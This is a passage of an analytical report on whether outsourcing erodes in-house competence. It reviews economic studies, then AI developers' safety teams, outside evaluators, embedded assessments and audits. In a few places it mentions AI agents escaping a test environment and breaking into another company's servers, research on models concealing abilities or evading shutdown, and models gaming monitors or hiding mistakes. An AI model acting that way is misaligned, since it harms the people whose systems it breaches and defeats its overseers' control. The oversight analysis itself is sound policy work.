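The two tasks require some of the same knowledge. Whoever drafts a patent application has to search for everything already public about the invention, because a patent must cover something new, and this search also shows which competitors are working on similar things. An outside lawyer learns this too, but doesn't know the client's plans well enough to see which competitors matter. An in-house patent attorney who finds a rival's application for an unusual drum bearing may remember that her own company plans to use one in two years.

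The firm needs this knowledge to challenge a rival's patent. It can ask the European Patent Office to cancel the patent through its opposition procedure at fairly low cost, but only within nine months of the grant. The firm has to notice the patent in time and know the field well enough to find a weakness in the patent.

Reitzig and Wagner collected records from 1980 to 2001 for 504 of the most active European patent applicants. For each year, they calculated the share of a firm's applications that outside lawyers had filed and counted the firm's oppositions to other companies' patents. Their main analysis covers 373 firms and 6,154 yearly observations, an average of more than 16 years per firm. This allowed them to use firm fixed effects, which compare each company with itself as its use of outside lawyers changed.

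They found that a firm that moved from filing all its patents in-house to outsourcing all of them would file 27 per cent fewer oppositions. Outsourcing half of them would mean about 14 per cent fewer. These figures allow for the number of patents the firm applied for, the range of technologies it worked in, several indicators of the patents' quality, and how much it used outside lawyers for oppositions.

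The outsourced work did not suffer. In a separate paper, Reitzig and Wagner found that the more firms used outside lawyers, the more successful they were at turning applications into patents. A manager who looked only at patent filing would have called the outsourcing a success, because the damage appeared in another department's work. The decay spiral involves the same kind of hidden damage, and here the evidence for it comes from hundreds of firms.

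The loss did not seem to speed up as firms outsourced more, so on this evidence even moderate outsourcing does some harm. Outsourcing may still be worthwhile if outside lawyers obtain enough additional patents.

### Keeping some work in every field

Reitzig and Wagner then looked at which patent applications the firms kept in-house. Suppose a company applies for 50 patents a year on motors and 50 on pumps, and wants to outsource half of the applications. It could outsource all the pump applications, or 25 of each kind. If it outsources all the pump applications, nobody inside the company has to keep up with competitors' pumps.

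A firm whose in-house and outside applications covered the same technologies in the same proportions filed about 7 per cent more oppositions than it would have with no overlap. Keeping some work in every field seems to help, but not nearly enough to offset a loss of 27 per cent. Reitzig and Wagner take the result as evidence that firms forget what they once knew, as well as missing new developments. They argue that if firms were only missing new developments, matching proportions would have no particular advantage, because some fields change faster than others and need more attention.

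The evidence for this part of the study is much weaker. The benefit of overlap was less stable when the researchers looked only at older patents, and their other checks did not all support it equally well. Different measures of forgetting gave results that they call counterintuitive. The overlap score also doesn't distinguish firms that did all their filing in-house from firms that divided the work by technology, since both received a zero.

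### How far the patent result goes

The 27 per cent figure is more reliable, but it measures oppositions rather than knowledge. A company that notices a rival's patent may leave it alone or negotiate a licence. If a new chief executive thinks patents matter less, the company may both outsource its filing and stop fighting its rivals, without losing any skill. Fixed effects don't remove this problem, because the change in view happens within the firm. Reitzig and Wagner accept that they can't rule out complicated selection effects of this sort. They also did not measure whether the oppositions succeeded, so a firm that filed fewer but better ones would look worse.

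Reitzig and Wagner also found, however, that firms that relied more on outside lawyers to handle the oppositions filed more of them. If the estimate is right, outsiders can be very useful for this work, perhaps because they know how to run a case once the client has told them which patent to attack. That would fit the idea of the informed buyer, though the researchers warn that their measure of who handled the oppositions is imperfect.

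Filing patents is also different from doing research. A company that outsources all its patent filing may still have thousands of scientists, who could spot some of the rivals that the lawyers' work no longer reveals. A company that outsourced its research too would have fewer people to spot them, so it might lose more. But its managers might watch a research contract more closely than a routine legal one. The study gives good evidence that outsourcing one task can weaken a related one, but it gives no figure that applies to a laboratory.

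### Large manufacturers that bought more and knew as much

Stephan (2010), in *Does Outsourcing Result in the Outsourcing of Technological Competencies?*, found much less reason to worry. He followed 50 of the world's largest corporate spenders on research and development (R&D) from 1983 to 2002. These firms made products such as cars, drugs, chemicals and electronics, and accounted for about a third of privately financed R&D in the OECD countries in 2002.

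Stephan measured outsourcing by value added as a percentage of sales. A carmaker that sells a car for £20,000 after buying £12,000 worth of parts and services to make it adds £8,000 of value, or 40 per cent. The average for the 50 companies fell from 38 per cent to 33 per cent, a relative drop of 13 per cent, so they were buying more from outside. He measured their knowledge by how widely their European patent applications were spread over 30 areas of technology. This spread narrowed by only 4 per cent.

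The companies that outsourced most did not narrow their patenting significantly more than the others. Narrowing depended instead on the range of products they sold. Companies tended to leave a technology when they left a whole line of business, but they tended to keep patenting in the same areas if they still sold the product and only bought more of its parts. This is what one would expect from Brusoni and Prencipe's work on aircraft engines. Stephan's companies came from outside the aerospace industry, so it seems to be fairly common for large manufacturers to maintain knowledge beyond what they make themselves.

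However, a sample of 50 is small, so the lack of a significant link does not mean there was no link. The estimate was of some narrowing, but given its margin of error, a company that reduced its value-added share by 10 per cent might on average have narrowed its patenting by as much as 6 per cent or broadened it by almost 3 per cent. The link between outsourcing and narrower patenting was significant before Stephan allowed for differences between industries.

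His choice of companies also makes a reassuring result more likely. All 50 were among the top 200 research spenders in 2002 and had stayed independent since 1983. A company that lost its competence in the 1990s and then shrank, or sold itself to a competitor, could not have been in the sample.

His measure captures the breadth of a company's knowledge but little of its depth. A company that halved its patenting in every area would have the same spread as before. Patents can also miss new kinds of competence. The computer and telecommunications companies narrowed their patenting more than the others, which Stephan attributes to their move into software and services, where they could patent much less in Europe.

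Most importantly, these companies mainly outsourced production. They were still spending enormous sums on their own research, so it isn't surprising that they still had patents in many fields. Stephan's study, like Branstetter and colleagues' study of Taiwanese electronics firms, therefore provides little evidence about firms that outsource the research itself. Stephan also suspects that a company loses more when it transfers a whole unit to a supplier, employees included, than when it signs a contract and keeps its people.

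### What happens to research staff

If outsourcing research causes firms to lose competence, one early sign should be that they employ fewer researchers. Two studies, of firms in Belgium and Denmark, found this, but with important exceptions.

Teirlinck, Dumont and Spithoven, in *Corporate decision-making in R&D outsourcing and the impact on internal R&D employment*, followed Belgian firms that did research regularly between 1999 and 2005. Their main analysis used 1,161 observations of 761 firms and looked at changes within each firm, which removes the effect of its permanent characteristics. When a firm started to outsource research or outsourced more of it, research staff became a smaller share of its workforce. Firms that started outsourcing moved an average of 28 per cent of their research budget outside.

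The change in research staff depended on the contractor. Their share of the workforce fell in firms that started using a research centre in their own region, but rose in firms that started using companies or universities outside it. Perhaps a nearby research centre often replaces work the firm used to do, while a firm that looks outside its region wants something new and needs people who can understand it. Teirlinck and colleagues had only 553 observations for this comparison, so these details are less certain than the overall result.

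Wang reports that the Belgian study also found a fall in the share of researchers when firms stopped outsourcing. That would be odd if outsourcing simply replaced researchers. Some firms may have been cutting both in-house and outsourced research, or hiring so many other people that researchers became a smaller share of the total.

Wang's own study counted the researchers and other specialists who worked on research and development at 2,285 Danish firms with research spending between 2007 and 2010. It also measured the depth and breadth of outsourcing separately. Depth is the share of the research budget that goes to outsiders, and breadth is the number of types of supplier, such as universities, technical institutes and foreign companies. The average firm spent 15 per cent of its research budget outside and employed 15 specialists.

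Firms that outsourced a larger share of their research employed fewer specialists, while firms that used more types of supplier employed more. The first result may be partly arithmetic, because Wang compares firms with the same total research budget. If a firm with a budget of £10 million raises its outside share from 15 to 30 per cent, its in-house budget falls from £8.5 million to £7 million. At the same cost per person, it would have to employ about 18 per cent fewer people, whether or not its competence had changed.

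But specialists also became a smaller share of the remaining research staff, which a smaller budget alone does not explain. Wang suggests that a firm that buys most of its research may replace scientists with technical employees who know a little about many subjects and can use the purchased results. These employees may be what the firm needs to build a product, but staff numbers can't show whether they can tell when a contractor has run the wrong experiment.

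The result for breadth is more encouraging. Wang argues that a firm that combines knowledge from many sources needs employees who understand each one, so it hires specialists as it adds suppliers. Causation could also run the other way, since a firm with many specialists will know more outsiders worth hiring. Either way, the Danish data don't support the idea that outsourcing always replaces experts. A firm that gives most of its research budget to one contractor may be in a very different position from one that gives small contracts to five kinds of supplier.

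### Competence or performance

The table compares the six studies. Reitzig and Wagner came closest to testing competence, because they measured how well firms did a task that depended on knowledge from the work they had outsourced.

| Study | What firms outsourced | What the researchers measured | Result | Lost competence or only lower performance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimpe and Kaiser | Research | Share of sales from products new to the market | Gains shrank as outsourcing grew; the fitted downturn lies beyond nearly all the data | Neither: smaller gains in performance |
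| Un and Rodríguez | Research | Number of new products | Direct use brought shrinking gains; in-house research reduced the benefit | Neither clearly: no measure of competence, and the turning points lie beyond the data |
| Reitzig and Wagner | Patent filing | Oppositions to other companies' patents | 27 per cent fewer after a complete move to outside lawyers | Probably lost competence, though some firms may have chosen to oppose less |
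| Stephan | Mainly production | Spread of patents over areas of technology | No significant link with outsourcing | No clear loss of breadth; depth not measured |
| Teirlinck and colleagues | Research | Research staff as a share of all employees | Fell when firms started or increased outsourcing, but rose with some distant contractors | Possible loss of competence, measured only by staff share |
| Wang | Research | Number of specialists and their share of research staff | Both lower with deeper outsourcing, higher with more types of supplier | Possible loss with deeper outsourcing, measured only by staffing |

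## What AI developers have done with safety teams and outside researchers

There are too few AI developers for a survey like Grimpe and Kaiser's. Most public information about their safety teams comes from company announcements, press reports and former employees, and most of it concerns OpenAI. Since 2024 OpenAI has closed or reorganised several of these teams while giving outside organisations more work. These changes don't by themselves show that the company is losing its in-house expertise, since people who change teams may take their skills with them.

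### The work of safety staff and outsiders

A developer's safety staff test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for bad behaviour, such as lying to a user. They also train models to do what the developer intends, which researchers call alignment. When a model misbehaves, they try to find out why, often by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act.

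At OpenAI, a group called safety systems handled much of this work. Johannes Heidecke ran the group from 2024 to 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that his work covered alignment, reward systems that score a model's answers against written rules during training, and tests for potentially dangerous abilities.

OpenAI calls those tests its preparedness work, and it revised the rules for them in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company continued to check whether a model could help create biological weapons or improve itself. The company also began research on whether a model could conceal its abilities, evade safeguards, copy itself or prevent people from shutting it down. These questions call for very different expertise. A virologist can judge a model's advice on growing a virus,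 but probably can't tell whether the model is concealing its abilities.

Outsiders do some of the same work. University and nonprofit researchers publish methods and findings that any developer can use. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test particular models, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Since the summer of 2026, outsiders have also investigated an incident at OpenAI's request and begun working inside the company.

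### OpenAI's teams from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Within days OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had come second to "shiny products".

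That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune that about 30 people at the company had once worked on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. He estimated that about 16 of them were left, though OpenAI may have counted differently.

OpenAI had an AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence. It closed the team in October 2024, when the team's head, Miles Brundage, left.

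By then OpenAI had set up another team, called mission alignment, whose job it described as helping employees and the public understand the company's mission. OpenAI closed the team in February 2026 and moved its six or seven members elsewhere in the company. Their leader, Josh Achiam, became chief futurist. If OpenAI's description of the team is right, closing it probably made little difference to how well the company could test a model.

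The reorganisation of July 2026 affected many more of the people who do that testing. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Heidecke left, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research manager.

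Press reports differed on what would happen to Heidecke's job. Stan wrote that OpenAI was looking for a permanent successor, while Jackson Chen's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026) said OpenAI would replace the role with an executive in charge of both research and safety. By mid-August an OpenAI spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety", so the job seems to have survived.

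### The dispute over the preparedness team

The same month, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them.

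Constantin (2026) summarised the newspaper's report for The Next Web in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work by subject, with different people responsible for biological risk and for cyberattacks. Nobody appeared to have lost a job.

OpenAI disputed this on 18 August. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

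In both accounts, specialists lead the work on each kind of risk, and that work continues. The accounts differ on whether these specialists still form a team. Constantin wrote that no single team now had the whole picture. According to OpenAI, Jain could still put that picture together, although she was also responsible for the company's other safety work. An outsider could resolve more of this disagreement by learning who decides whether a model is too dangerous to release and whether the specialists still review each other's findings.

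### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals, and on 8 October the three posted a letter they had sent to the groups overseeing safety at OpenAI.

OpenAI answered the next day in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. It did not describe the information or how the researchers had mishandled it.

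ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the researchers' account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, but he said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working on OpenAI's commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI, which involved sharing material across companies. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details first. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

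They also feared that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage other employees from disagreeing openly about safety. They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

Both sides could be partly right. Someone whose job is to explain a company's systems to an investigator has to decide many times a week what he may share, and could break a rule while trying to do the job well. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had said they could share. But on Korbak's account, OpenAI lost at least one employee who had been a link between its staff and an outside evaluator.

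### Teams at other developers

Safety staff have joined and left other companies too, and some teams have grown. Anthropic hired Leike in May 2024 to lead research on the same problem he worked on at OpenAI. It has also lost senior people, including Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team and resigned in February 2026.

Researchers at Google DeepMind wrote in August 2024 that their AGI safety and alignment team had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by 37 per cent so far in 2024, so it had nearly doubled in about twenty months.

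Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI teams. It has continued to use outside evaluators. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a May 2026 assessment of Meta's Muse Spark model.

In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had laid off its ethics and society team, which had employed about 30 people at its peak in 2020 and had shrunk to seven by the end of 2022. But Microsoft reported in 2024 that the total number of its employees working on responsible AI had grown from 350 to more than 400 in the second half of 2023. More than half of them worked on it full-time.

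At the other extreme, xAI, Elon Musk's company, had only two or three people working on safety for most of 2025, according to a February 2026 report in The Washington Post.

These figures are a poor basis for ranking developers. Microsoft's total includes people who work on fairness and privacy, while Google DeepMind's growth figures cover researchers who study the risks of very capable AI. Most of the figures are also more than two years old, and developers have grown a great deal since then. If a safety team doubles while the rest of the company triples, each member of the team has more models and colleagues to keep track of.

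### Grants and tests before release

The loosest arrangement between a developer and outside researchers is a grant. In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its service for training models. As it explains in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the money is for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Its suggested topics include:

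- making a model better at defending computers without making it much better at attacking them
- building safeguards that survive further training
- finding out why training a model on one narrow kind of harmful behaviour can make it behave badly in general
- detecting models that learn to game the systems that monitor them.

Researchers can also propose their own topics. The credits pay for computing rather than salaries, so they are most useful to people who already have a university or nonprofit job.

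OpenAI pays outsiders for more specific work. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds. Independent evaluators apply their own tests to a model, often before release. Subject experts try tasks from their field. For example, OpenAI asked biologists to judge how much a model would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. Outsiders may also review OpenAI's methods when the experiments are too large for them to repeat.

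METR carried out a review of this kind in 2025, before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss. OpenAI had trained the model to be as dangerous as possible to estimate what a malicious user could do with it. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations about the method. OpenAI reported adopting nine and gave METR its reasons for rejecting the others. METR thought the company had at least partly addressed all six of the most urgent recommendations. One concerned a biology test that had overestimated the models' performance. OpenAI switched to a corrected version and retested all the models.

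OpenAI's standard terms require testers to sign non-disclosure agreements and let the company review and approve their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. Anything testers learn from a model counts as confidential while the model is unreleased. OpenAI offers to pay all testers, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

Outside testers have often had little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects examples from developers' and evaluators' own reports. METR had two weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, had eight days for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. METR did most of its work on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week, and the UK's AI Security Institute received Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch. A longer test lets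 evaluators design new experiments and repeat the ones that go wrong, but it takes up more of the developer's staff time and can delay a release.

Even a thorough test of a finished model can come too late. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argued that no such test could have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A developer's staff may also use a model for months before the public can. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, which evaluators can't check by questioning the model.

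### Investigations that OpenAI commissioned

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI asked METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August. Unlike a pre-release test, the investigation required reconstructing what OpenAI's systems and staff had already done, so the investigators depended on employees such as Korbak for information.

Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026) in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. OpenAI could therefore draw on expertise that a foundation had largely paid to develop. But Stan also reports that the foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but only if Anthropic and OpenAI sold shares to the public. If he is right, much of the money for checking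 AI companies will depend on what investors think those companies are worth.

On 22 September OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include giving the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

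An embedded assessor works inside a developer for weeks or months and examines its internal models, data and tests. Anthropic promised such a programme first, and on 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four organisations that would take part in a pilot.

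The assessors' tasks differ considerably. The table draws on their announcements and on the company documents quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
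| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training, to help find and correct problems | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a further test of OpenAI's monitors is planned |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

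Goodfire's role is close to ordinary research outsourcing. Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work. He also mentioned a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but that Goodfire declined. The other three are mainly there to check OpenAI's claims about its models.

Transluce has published the most detailed terms, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' full chains of thought. They can also see some of the company's internal tests and a large number of records from earlier training and testing. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access. It also pays for the computing and approves the people Transluce sends, checking them for security problems and conflicts of interest.

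Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and Transluce can't publish results on models that remain internal. It can report what access OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the complete version. Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee.

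Apollo has similar rights to explain the limits of its work, as it describes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation, such as an engineer's remark that a monitor was switched off for a week, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

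Several safety researchers criticised the pilot in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that these conversations matter because they reveal an assessor's blind spots. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

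OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that there is a procedure for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot because the assessors were credible and OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but thought it fell well short of Altman's promise.

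EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might not be able to reach a definite conclusion. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not yet agreed the details.

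## Whether AI developers face the same decay

OpenAI's embedded assessors could strengthen its safety work or, over several years, replace some of it. For an AI developer to lose competence as Fiat did, skilled staff would have to stop doing the work, and outsiders would have to replace them instead of checking their work. The work would have to depend on details that outsiders can't see. The remaining staff would have to lose the ability to use the outsiders' findings, and the company would have to be slow to regain it. The evidence is much better for some of these conditions than for others.

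### Has the work left the firm?

Most of OpenAI's known changes moved safety staff between teams, and specialists in biological risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement still work there. A washing-machine company that splits up its motor department and moves the engineers to the drum and software teams has not outsourced anything. The new arrangement may even work better. Fiat's experts could do little for its car projects while they worked in separate research centres. A safety researcher who sits with the people training a model can hear about a change to the reward system on the day they make it, when it is still easy to reverse.

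But scattering specialists isolates them. The only safety researcher in a team of forty has nobody to check her reasoning and no junior colleague to train. If she leaves, her manager may replace her with another product engineer, because the team's targets concern the product. The company would then lose her skill through turnover, which hurt the Mississippi ambulance companies more than forgetting did. So the loss of almost half of OpenAI's roughly 30 AGI risk staff, as estimated by Daniel Kokotajlo, probably matters more than the closing of any one team. But his estimate dates from 2024 and leaves out everyone OpenAI has hired since.

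### What an auditor can and can't give a developer

The main advocates of outside evaluation don't want it to replace in-house work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information should verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against agreed standards. It describes auditing as a complement to a company's own safety work, not a replacement for it.

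They give two reasons why a developer shouldn't rely only on its own checks. First, its staff can't foresee every risk a new system creates, and people in a close team tend to share assumptions and keep their doubts to themselves. Second, the company profits from releasing the model, so managers may press the safety team to narrow its tests or approve the release early.

Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, go further and call self-evaluation structurally incapable of ensuring safety. Besides citing the commercial incentive, they point out that in-house testers are mostly adults with technical jobs. A security researcher may recognise manipulation in a message that a child would take for a friendly chat. They also note that developers test a model before release, while its users and attackers keep changing afterwards. They cite a report by the security company CrowdStrike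 that attackers were using 42 per cent of exploited vulnerabilities before their public disclosure.

*Frontier AI Auditing* has several contributors who work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably gain work from its proposals, and Williams and Scurrell both belonged to OpenAI's network of outside testers. Their arguments about incentives are still convincing, because other industries have had the same conflict of interest. They have less evidence on how much outsiders add, and Williams and Scurrell leave it to future research to measure how many more failures in-house and outside testing find together than in-house testing finds alone.

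Even a perfect auditor would not make the developer competent. In the United States, the firm that audits a listed company may not also keep its books, because it would then be checking its own work. A firm that audits an AI developer has the same problem. It can report that a monitor misses one deceptive message in five and still be independent, but if it designs a better monitor, it has an interest in finding that the new one works. So the more strictly an auditor protects its independence, the more the developer needs its own staff who can fix the problems the auditor finds.

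Most audits also depend on the audited company's competence. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and consider the first the peak of current practice and the top two not yet feasible. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and only at the highest could they rule out serious deception. Today's auditors therefore need the developer's staff to keep accurate records and to know which ones matter. Railtrack, for example, could not have given an auditor a list of its cracked rails.

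Audits might build competence indirectly. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect an independent review may invest in safeguards earlier, and that auditors who work with several companies can pass on good methods. But managers under pressure to save money could also treat a favourable audit as a reason to employ fewer testers. Williams and Scurrell warn that audits can decay into rituals that produce documents without assurance. A developer that had cut its testers and relied on such audits would have no real check on its systems and little skill to test them itself.

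Outside audits could replace in-house evaluation sooner at the companies that buy AI models than at those that develop them. Brundage and colleagues want businesses and government agencies to rely on shared audits instead of evaluating each model themselves, particularly if they have little safety expertise. This would save much duplicated work, but it could also leave a hospital with nobody who notices that the audit didn't cover the way its doctors use the model.

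### How much safety work depends on details of training

Much safety work is systemic, like adding a heat pump to a washing machine, which would force changes throughout the machine. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model hides its mistakes from users. The cause may be a reward system that gave high scores to answers that merely looked complete, training data with many examples of people covering up errors, or a late change to the model's instructions. Each cause needs a different fix, and changing the reward system might make the model worse at writing software. An outsider with a user account can discover the problem, but finding its cause probably requires knowing how the company trained the model.

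Brundage and colleagues make a similar argument about whole companies. They argue that risk comes from how models, surrounding software, hardware and management procedures interact, so a careful test of the model alone can mislead. They want auditors to interview staff and to examine the inner workings of models, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, and minutes of its decisions. They also note that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems.

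Other safety work is easy to separate from the rest. Biologists can write questions about growing a virus without knowing how a company trained its model, and a security researcher can look for ways around the model's safeguards from a laptop at home. A developer can buy such tests from several suppliers and reuse them on the next model. Williams and Scurrell also want child psychologists and experts on ageing to help test models. Most developers never had that expertise, so buying it would not cause them to lose it.

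Limits on outsiders' access weaken outside checks, as critics of OpenAI's pilot complained, but they also protect a developer's own competence, because it can't outsource work that nobody outside is able to do. If assessors eventually get nearly the same access as employees, they could check a developer much better, but they could also do more of its safety work for it. To stay competent, the developer would then have to choose to continue doing that work itself.

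### Who inside can use an outside finding

Developers have acted on at least some outside findings. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems in models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that the developers then dealt with them.

In 2025, METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested its gpt-oss models. OpenAI adopted about half of the recommendations it received and explained to METR why it rejected the rest. Those explanations are a good sign, since a company without experts might have accepted every recommendation or ignored them all. However, this happened before the reorganisation of July 2026, so it only shows what OpenAI's staff could do at the time.

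Findings that a developer ignored are much harder to document. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes, and that the public often can't tell whether somebody softened or withheld a bad result. Developers and evaluators both have reason to publicize a problem that the developer fixed, but an ignored problem may become public only after an accident. The public record therefore probably makes developers look more responsive than they are.

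OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, who had been in contact with METR about its Hugging Face investigation. Whoever was right about the dismissal, its effect on OpenAI's ability to use METR's report depends on how many of his colleagues understood the investigation as well as he did. If several did, OpenAI can appoint another go-between. If very few did, OpenAI lost part of that ability, and Cohen and Levinthal's warning about relying on one link to the outside world applies.

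### Microsoft rebuilds what it had bought from OpenAI

A loss of skill matters less if a company can quickly reverse it, as Microsoft has recently tried to do in model development. For years it relied on OpenAI for its most capable models. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the companies' agreement barred Microsoft from its own AGI research and limited the computing power it could use to train a model. Mustafa Suleyman joined Microsoft in March 2024, along with other researchers from his start-up Inflection. In November 2025, with the restrictions gone, he announced a superintelligence team that included people from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. He expected Microsoft to need several years to get fully onto this path.

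The early results came faster than that. *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026) announced seven in-house models that June. Microsoft had trained the main reasoning model from scratch, without distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). By July, Microsoft had moved some features from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to its own, as *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reported.

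In October, Microsoft announced that it had finished pre-training a much larger model, MAI-Base-2. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* that the run took 38 days in August and September, on about 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Suleyman told staff that the model was better than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and had needed a quarter as much computing power.

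A public comparison followed in November, after OpenAI proposed that all developers report how well their models predict text. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, where lower is better. Suleyman described this as in the same ballpark as the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4 had scored about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest models were below 0.8. A year after announcing its team, Microsoft was therefore close to its former main supplier at this stage of the work, though still behind OpenAI's best models.

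This is good evidence against Cohen and Levinthal's suspicion that a firm can't hire its way back to competence. But few companies could do what Microsoft did. It spent $115.95 billion on capital projects in its 2026 financial year. It had also kept its own AI research organisation throughout, so it still had people who could judge candidates. Its October 2025 agreement with OpenAI, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, gave it rights to the confidential methods behind OpenAI's models until 2030 at the latest. Most clients don't get that kind of access to a supplier's methods. According to *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Suleyman's private comparisons drew on technical information that Microsoft holds about OpenAI's models.

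Rebuilding has also improved Microsoft's bargaining position. Ehsan points out that Microsoft keeps the profit it would otherwise give up whenever its own model answers a query, and that having an alternative limits what OpenAI can demand. This is the opposite of the decay spiral, because Microsoft showed that it could take the work back.

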